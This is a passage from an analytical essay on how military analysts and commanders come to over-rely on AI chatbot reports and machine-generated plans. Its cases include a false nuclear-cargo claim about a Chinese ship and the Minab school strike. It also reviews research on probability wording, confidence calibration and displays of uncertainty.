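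Important details are also missing or inconsistent. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "with a coat of paint on top", in the Romanian version of the quotation. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed both the secret and the public material into the chatbot, while most other accounts say the chatbot combined them. If the analyst supplied everything, the chatbot misread it. If the chatbot searched the databases itself, it might also have retrieved an unrelated record, which would be harder for the analyst to notice.

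### Did the format help the error to pass?

It is plausible that commanders believed a chatbot's mistake because it reached them in a familiar format, but the published accounts don't establish this. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the standard report as a document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Știrile ProTV makes almost the same remark, and neither attributes it to a source. According to The Maritime Executive, the report was "formatted like any other" and commanders treated it as accurate. Hindustan Times likewise writes that officials treated it as regular intelligence.

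These statements describe how officials handled the report, but not how they would have handled the same claim in rougher form. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer with the note "The chatbot thinks this is nuclear equipment," officials might have asked for the manifest immediately. Or they might still have sent aircraft while they checked, because the claim was alarming, there was a war on and the ship was moving. They may also have trusted the report because it came from a colleague with access to secret intercepts. A human analyst who misread the manifest would have used the same format and perhaps caused the same reaction.

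There is still good reason to suspect the format. Before language models, filling in a standard report took time, and an analyst who went through the evidence to do it could notice that the manifest didn't support the conclusion. An analyst who has AI write the report can skip that work, so a finished layout, like polished prose, is no longer much evidence that someone has examined the evidence.

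Using AI to write the report may also have hidden where the conclusion came from. Officials apparently learned that a chatbot was involved only when they looked more closely, so either the report didn't mention it or its readers missed it. A transcript of the analyst's conversation with the chatbot would have made the chatbot's role obvious. But TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the boarding force. If several people approved it assuming someone else had verified the cargo, the failure would be mainly procedural.

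The analyst overrelied on the chatbot, and so did the planners for as long as they acted on the report. No account quotes the chatbot's answer, so it is unclear whether its wording influenced the analyst. The Indian Express uses the word "confidently" about hallucinations in general, not about this answer.

The case also goes against one premise of the argument about operators, that they often can't check a report for themselves. Someone was able to check this report, and the check worked, but aircraft were already in the air. A check before distribution would have needed the same information and carried far less risk.

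One of CNN's sources said this wasn't an isolated hallucination, and several said young analysts in particular tend to trust these tools without questioning them enough. Some intelligence officials said AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. None of these accounts includes a count, so they can't show how often such errors occur. News reports are also a biased sample, because correct reports written with AI aren't newsworthy and errors that nobody catches go unreported.

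Whatever the rate, many people now have access to such tools. The Pentagon has reported that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, within five months, according to TechRadar. Analysts and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines covers how to use the technology, The Indian Express reports. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI had problems with collaboration and staffing. The audit gives some reason to doubt that checking is consistent across the department, though it isn't about the ship.

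### The strike on the school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, described earlier, is sometimes cited as a similar case. It was much deadlier, but the evidence that a model's output contributed to it is much weaker.

Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that AI-supported targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the wider bombing campaign, which enabled the United States to hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. But people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates for the school strike from intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had not updated it to show the school.

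Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. These sources may have reasons to defend the software or to blame someone else for the strike. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes the strike to a missed note that identified the site as a school. In that article, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, says it is inexcusable for a command to fail to verify its intelligence. He adds that the military let targeting decline as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, so much that in 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs.

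An independent investigation began in March 2026 and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but its results had not been published when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* appeared. So far, none of these accounts suggests that anyone approved the target because a report was well written, though the investigation's results could change that.

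If the preliminary findings are right, Minab shows that tables, like prose, can mislead. Coordinates are structured data with no persuasive wording, but they can still be years out of date. A table like the one about the launcher helps only if it includes the date of each piece of evidence and somebody reads it.

Speed could make checking less likely. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written about the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and about 5,000 a day with them. She argued that this was eroding the ability to verify or cross-check. If 100 people split the targets and worked eight-hour shifts, they would have 48 minutes for each target at the lower rate and less than ten at the higher one. The military might not run the system at full capacity,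 and some targets may be quick to confirm, but ten minutes would often be too short to find a note in another database that the assessment left out.

### Why a detailed plan can seem more likely

A mission plan has to describe the current situation and predict what will happen. The prediction is usually a sequence of events in which each step makes the next seem natural. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that this kind of detail can make people overestimate the chance of an outcome.

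They tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of whom were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations, also in 1983. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high estimates.)

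That ordering is impossible, because every future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$\Pr(A\text{ and }B)\leq\Pr(B)$$

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events in it. Tversky and Kahneman found it when they asked students to estimate the probability of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2% for such a flood from any cause, but 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

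Critics have argued that the wording of the questions caused some of these errors. In the best-known example, 85% of 142 students thought it more probable that a woman called Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "plausible". This objection is weaker against the experiment with the forecasters, who each saw only one version and so had nothing to contrast it with. People also do better when they think in numbers of cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the combination a higher figure. That share was 25% when they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description.

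The same can happen with a plan. In another invented example, a staff officer thinks there is a 70% chance that engineers will clear a road by noon. If they do, a convoy has an 80% chance of reaching its depot before dark, and if they don't, it has a 10% chance. "The engineers clear the road by noon and the convoy arrives before dark" has a probability of 0.70 × 0.80, or 56%. "The convoy arrives before dark" has a probability of 59%, because it also includes the 3% chance that the convoy arrives before dark even though the road wasn't cleared by noon. The longer version may still sound more convincing, because it explains how the convoy will get there.

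This doesn't make detailed plans worse than vague ones. A commander who learns that engineers are available has a good reason to expect the convoy to arrive. The mistake is to treat a step that still has to go right as another reason for confidence. The forecasters' error may also have been partly that people who saw only the suspension of relations didn't think of anything that could cause it, and so put its probability too low. A written scenario can correct that oversight.

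A language model can supply this sort of detail for any plan it is asked to support, including a bad one. Longer explanations from models also made readers more confident without improving their judgement, as described earlier. However, Tversky and Kahneman varied the content of the scenarios, not the quality of the writing. Their results suggest that a plausible sequence of events could mislead even in clumsy prose, and that telling a model to write more plainly would not remove the problem.

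### Machine-generated courses of action

Researchers have already used language models to write military plans. In *COA-GPT*, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory describe a system that takes mission information as text and images, adds military doctrine to the model's instructions and produces courses of action (COAs) within seconds. A commander can comment on a plan and have the model revise it. The researchers tested the plans in a version of the computer game StarCraft II adapted to resemble a military operation, and compared the results with those of programs trained by reinforcement learning.

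Running the plans in a game tested their content better than a fluency score would have, because the simulated forces succeeded or failed regardless of how well the plans were written. But a game leaves out much that could go wrong in a real operation, and the test couldn't show whether a commander would notice a bad plan before approving it.

In 2025, the US Air Force compared software with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It reported that in the second experiment, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated about 30 times as many options as teams without it, with similar error rates. In the third, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best software's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those from human planners, who took about 19 minutes.

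Those figures are a strong argument against rejecting machine-generated plans on principle. A commander who accepted every plan from the best software would have approved an unworkable one 3% of the time, compared with 52% for one who accepted every human plan. But the figures come from the Air Force's own summaries, and they compare the best software with human planners in general. The experiments also used set problems, so they don't show how the software would perform if its input included, for instance, a false report about a ship's cargo.

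Robert Claude, a major general in the US Space Force, was more cautious when he described the results of an experiment in September 2025. He said that the AI produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the AI's plans were completely viable. The errors he described were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather. A sensor specialist might see that at once, but a commander reading ten orderly plans could easily miss it.

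Checking can also take up the time the software saves. If a staff needs five minutes to check each plan, ten plans take 50 minutes. With 97% of plans viable, the chance that at least one of the ten is flawed is about 26%, assuming flaws are independent. A commander who has time to check only one plan should check the one they intend to use. The other nine still have some value as alternatives, but they remain untested.

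The reported results of these experiments cover speed, the number of plans and their viability. None compares the same plan in different wording, so they provide no evidence about whether fluent or confident prose makes a commander more likely to approve a flawed plan. The software was also built for planning, and its output may look quite unlike a chatbot's.

A 2026 survey of AI systems for open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public material such as news articles and social media) found a similar gap in testing. Researchers do not test how well people make decisions with systems that draft intelligence reports. The German trial of deepCOM came closer to this than most evaluations because it scored soldiers' answers rather than the tool's prose, but it only compared having the tool with not having it.

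Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of officers the table about the rocket launcher and another group the paragraph, then asking both how likely the launcher is to be in the warehouse and whether they would approve a strike. They would need a range of cases with known outcomes, including some where the right decision is to act, because a format that only made officers more reluctant would prevent wrong strikes but also cause them to miss real targets. They would also need a third group that received the paragraph with "55%" in its last sentence. If that group did as well as the officers with the table, the problem would be the missing number rather than the prose, and adding it would be enough.

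## Wording and layout that reduce overreliance

One of the easiest remedies is to add "55%" to the paragraph about the rocket launcher. Others include standard words for probability, marks on doubtful passages, and layouts that list each claim with its source. A good remedy makes readers reject more wrong output while they go on accepting right output. The first of these alone is easy to achieve, since a reader who rejects everything never overrelies. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's answers reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

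### Standard words for probability

Intelligence agencies had trouble with words like "likely" long before language models existed. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official who had read the estimate assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

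In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent used this episode to argue for a fixed scale. He cut his original eleven terms to five because the evidence was seldom good enough for finer distinctions. He also wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to strengthen it with words like "serious".

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", objected that the scale gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully chosen shade of meaning. Kent admitted this and wrote that he deplored it. According to an editors' note on a later copy of his essay, his efforts to put numbers on these judgements did not prevail.

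US intelligence agencies have since adopted something similar. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Under the directive, an analyst who expresses a likelihood has to use the terms below or a matching set of synonyms.

| Kent's term | Kent's range | Directive 203 term | Directive 203 range |
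|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| | | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| | | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

A scale only helps if readers know and use it. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported an early survey, published by the CIA, that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, suggests that each person interprets such expressions fairly consistently but that people differ widely. For example, one reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%.

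Printing a table that converts the words to probabilities doesn't fix this. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises experiments with the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. People's readings of the terms matched the official ranges poorly, and seeing the table helped only slightly. People also underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. A commander who reads "almost certain" as 80% might hold back when the evidence justifies acting, so vague words can cause underreliance as well as overreliance.

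Official scales also define the same term differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% in NATO's scale, 66–90% in EFSA's and 66–100% in the IPCC's. An 85% judgement is "likely" in NATO's scale but "very likely" under Directive 203. A language model has probably learned the word from all these sources and from ordinary conversation, so anyone who wants it to follow one scale has to specify which.

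A more promising solution is to put the numbers in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this and three other formats for the directive's ranges on 924 people. In a later experiment, described in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, 1,202 online participants read a hypothetical intelligence assessment based on NATO's scale. Their readings matched the official meaning significantly better when they saw numerical ranges, with or without the words, than when they saw words alone. Another approach is to base the scale on how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that readers understood such scales better than the official American and British ones.

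These experiments measured whether readers understood the intended probability, not whether they then accepted right statements and rejected wrong ones, which also depends on how accurate the probability was. Standard terms also don't solve the launcher problem. If a report makes four independent claims and each is "very likely" under the directive, the chance that all four are right could be from 41% (0.80⁴) to 81% (0.95⁴). That range runs from "unlikely" to "very likely" on the directive's scale, so the conclusion needs its own percentage.

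### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes between the probability that a judgement is true and the analyst's confidence in reaching it. An analyst who knows almost nothing about whether a bridge is mined might write "50%", the same figure that excellent evidence supports for a fair coin landing heads. The difference matters to a commander because one new photograph could change the figure for the bridge a great deal, while one more coin toss would hardly change the figure for the coin.

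Under Directive 203, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the launcher is likely in the warehouse" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader might remember only "high confidence". An analyst could comply by writing, "The launcher is likely in the warehouse. We have low confidence in this judgement, because the last observation is a day old."

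Despite the rule, agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels meant, and analysts seemed to default to "moderate", according to a National Intelligence University paper that covers developments up to April 2019. Part of the difficulty is that the same facts affect judgements of both likelihood and confidence. In the paper's example, an analyst writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then expresses low confidence in that judgement. This makes no sense, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

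People can also misunderstand the word "confidence" when a chatbot displays it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A label intended to prevent overreliance could therefore lead readers like her to trust an answer without checking it.

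### What a model would need to use these terms truthfully

A model could use "very likely" truthfully only if 80 to 95% of the claims it described that way were right. This would have to hold for the kind of claim the operator reads, not just for exam questions. The model would also need to generally rate right claims as more likely than wrong ones, since calling every claim "likely" would not help anyone decide which to check.

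The reader needs the probability that a claim is true, and the probabilities a model gives to its next words are not enough by themselves to show this. A model might give "depot" a low probability only because "warehouse" would have fitted equally well, even if it gives almost no probability to the building being anything else.

Developers can train models to state that probability. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes early work in which researchers trained GPT-3 to attach figures such as "61%" to its answers. Other researchers trained models with a simulated listener who accepts or rejects each answer. This method comes close to the standard for a good remedy, because the wording fails if the listener accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

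More recent methods add a score for stated confidence to reinforcement learning. Ordinary training of this kind rewards a correct answer and ignores how sure the model claimed to be. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a group of methods that add a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is best on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. A common example is the Brier score. If a model states confidence $c$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is $(c-y)^2$. When the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average penalty is

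$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, and the second is zero only when $c=p$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60% and about 0.36 if it states 95%. Bluffing therefore doesn't improve a model's expected score, whereas it does on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

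*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses a reward of this type and notes that, without such training, stated confidence often depends on how the model is prompted for it and may stay too high. Training is also difficult because the model can only learn from the confidence values it produces. If it almost always writes "95%", it produces few lower values that the scoring rule can reward.

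A mission plan contains many claims, so a single confidence score for the whole document would be of little use. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a method called LoVeC, which trains a model to add a confidence score to each statement in a long answer. The paper also notes that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence estimates never change what it writes. An operator would rather have a model look up the cargo manifest than accurately report that it is 50% sure of the cargo.

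The numbers then have to be put into words. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) corrects a model's confidence numerically, then has a language model rewrite the answer to match. The paper reports improvements but calls calibration in language "largely unsolved". In simulations, the simpler rule described earlier, which matches wording to internal confidence, also made readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

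*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that training on text teaches a model to imitate confident wording but not to judge when that confidence is justified, and that a model's self-assessment gets worse on unfamiliar data. The paper promotes a rival kind of model, and its claim about training is less convincing for a model trained with a scoring rule. But unfamiliar data is a serious problem for military use. An enemy can change its equipment or put out decoys, and a model that was well calibrated on last year's images might then be badly overconfident. Even a well-calibrated model would report only likelihood. To report confidence in the evidence too, it would need each source's age and quality of access, which it often won't have been given.

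### Where to show the uncertainty

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested whether it matters where in an answer uncertainty appears. The researchers analysed responses from 192 people in the United States who had university degrees and did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from fixed answers by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument (the "relation level"). The last group saw individual words shaded red according to the probability the model had given them.

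| Uncertainty shown for | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Own final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.7% | 17.3% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 55.1% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| Relations between arguments | 51.9% | 18.0% | 64.6% |
| Single words | 57.3% | 11.4% | 64.8% |

None of the displays was a good remedy. Shading single words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, but people accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones, perhaps because the many unshaded words looked reassuring. People who saw a score for the whole answer accepted slightly more wrong answers and rejected slightly more right ones. However, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how well people's agreement tracked the AI's correctness.

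The displays had clearer effects on confidence and checking. People's confidence in their own final answers was 4.25 out of 5 when they saw no uncertainty score, 4.09 when they saw a score for the whole answer, and 3.96 when they saw scores for relations. The relation diagram also made people check less. They clicked a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%.

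The displays might have done better with better uncertainty estimates. The researchers used common estimation methods and deliberately did not select answers based on how good the estimates were. Such estimates are often overconfident even when the answer is wrong. The three displays also looked quite different, so the results can't be attributed to location alone.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *U-Lens* to give readers more help in dealing with doubtful passages. It marks doubtful words, sentences and relations in a long answer and ranks them by how likely they are to lack factual support. For each one, it explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. In the test, 18 people aged 18 to 26 prepared an answer by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for a teammate, and could make only five checks. Each person did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labelled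 every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

With U-Lens, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8 and found the work less demanding. They were right about the passages they checked 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% with the labels, but with so few people the difference was not significant. The experiment did not count the errors people accepted without checking, and it had no group reading unmarked text, so it doesn't show how U-Lens would affect overreliance overall.

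Some participants' comments suggest that U-Lens's marks may make readers more likely to miss errors the system leaves unmarked. One admitted to not reading the unmarked content very carefully, and another said they would never have checked a sentence that U-Lens had left unmarked.

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested simpler indicators on a much larger sample of 5,151 American users of generative AI. Each user saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. The answer came with a high or low confidence indicator (a label, a percentage or a speech bubble), source icons, source icons and matching wording, or none of these.

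People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Their ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by almost the same amount, at 3.77 and 3.62. The indicators did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because they shifted ratings of both by about the same amount, as one would expect, since the researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness. The type of indicator no longer mattered when participants learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured trust rather than reliance, because participants only rated the answers and did not have to act on them.

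### Claims in fields instead of prose

Directive 203 also contains most of what a structured report would need. Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is, and keep the underlying information apart from their own assumptions and judgements. They should also assess plausible alternatives. Each of these requirements could become a field. An invented record for a claim like the one about the Chinese ship might look like this:

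| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme |
| Likelihood | Likely (55–80%) |
| Source and date | Cargo manifest, 2 April |
| Passage in the source | "Pressure vessels, 4 units" |
| Main alternative | Ordinary industrial equipment |
| Who compared the claim with the source | Nobody yet |

The last three entries would probably have made an officer hesitate. A paragraph could contain the same information, but a missing fact is easier to notice when it leaves an empty field. Quoting the passage also makes checking easier than providing a link, which many people never open. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts for this reason, and some had followed a chatbot's links to websites that did not exist.

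Ordinary software should copy the date and the quotation directly from the database, so that the model can't invent them. Even then, the record has weaknesses that prose can avoid. Separate records don't show how claims depend on one another, and someone still has to work out the probability of the conclusion. Like a standard intelligence report, a completed form may also look as though somebody has examined the evidence.

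The US Defense Intelligence Agency has tried parts of this layout. Marchio, in *If the Weatherman Can*, recounts that the agency's director in the 1970s wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. According to the National Intelligence University paper, the agency experimented in 1976 with percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for the analyst's confidence in the sources. It later dropped the experiment, although some of its reports continued to give numerical probabilities.

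*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national security professionals who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This caution is useful if the risky action is a mistake, but it could also stop someone from acting on a correct assessment, and the finding does not separate the two cases. The experiments also did not involve a language model or compare prose with a set of fields. They support giving the probability as a number, but they don't show whether the rest of the layout would help operators judge assessments better.

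Friedman and colleagues found that participants who estimated probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they used numbers, especially the poorer performers. An analyst who fills in the likelihood field could have the same problem. Training may help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of it significantly reduced overconfidence among nearly 2,000 national security officials, though the study concerned their own judgements, not their reliance on a machine's.

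### When there is no time to check

An operator with only a few minutes might ignore hedges and tables, or switch to a tool that gives a direct answer. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said she probably wouldn't check sources if she was in a rush. Kent similarly worried about analysts who dull their readers with too many unimportant "possibles".

This is a good objection to hedging every report, but it is weaker if the model mainly hedges reports that are likely to be wrong. Suppose an operator receives 100 reports, 10 of them wrong, and the model hedges 20. If it hedges at random, about two of the hedged reports will be wrong. If its hedges match the actual errors reasonably well, eight might be. An operator with time to check only 20 reports can check the hedged ones, and an operator with no time to check any can decline to act on those 20.

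| | Hedges placed at random | Hedges that follow accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports caught by checking the hedged ones | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong reports accepted if the operator rejects all hedged ones | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Right reports rejected in that case | 18 of 90 | 12 of 90 |

Informative hedges are thus most valuable when time is short, because they show operators which reports to check. They lead to fewer errors of both kinds than random hedges, although 12 right reports still go unused if nobody can check them. U-Lens gives some support for using hedges to direct checks, since people with a limited number of checks used them better when the marks were more precise. But the participants had no deadline, and people under real pressure might not look at the marks. The two wrong reports without hedges are also a danger, because an operator who has learned to rely on hedges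 has little reason to check those reports.

Operators would need feedback, or a published record of how often hedged and unhedged reports proved wrong, to learn that the hedges were informative. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err towards low confidence, because people lost the most trust when a confident answer turned out to be wrong. That may suit a developer who wants to keep users' trust. But if a model built this way hedged 90 of the 100 reports, an operator with time to check 20 would be choosing which ones to check almost at random.
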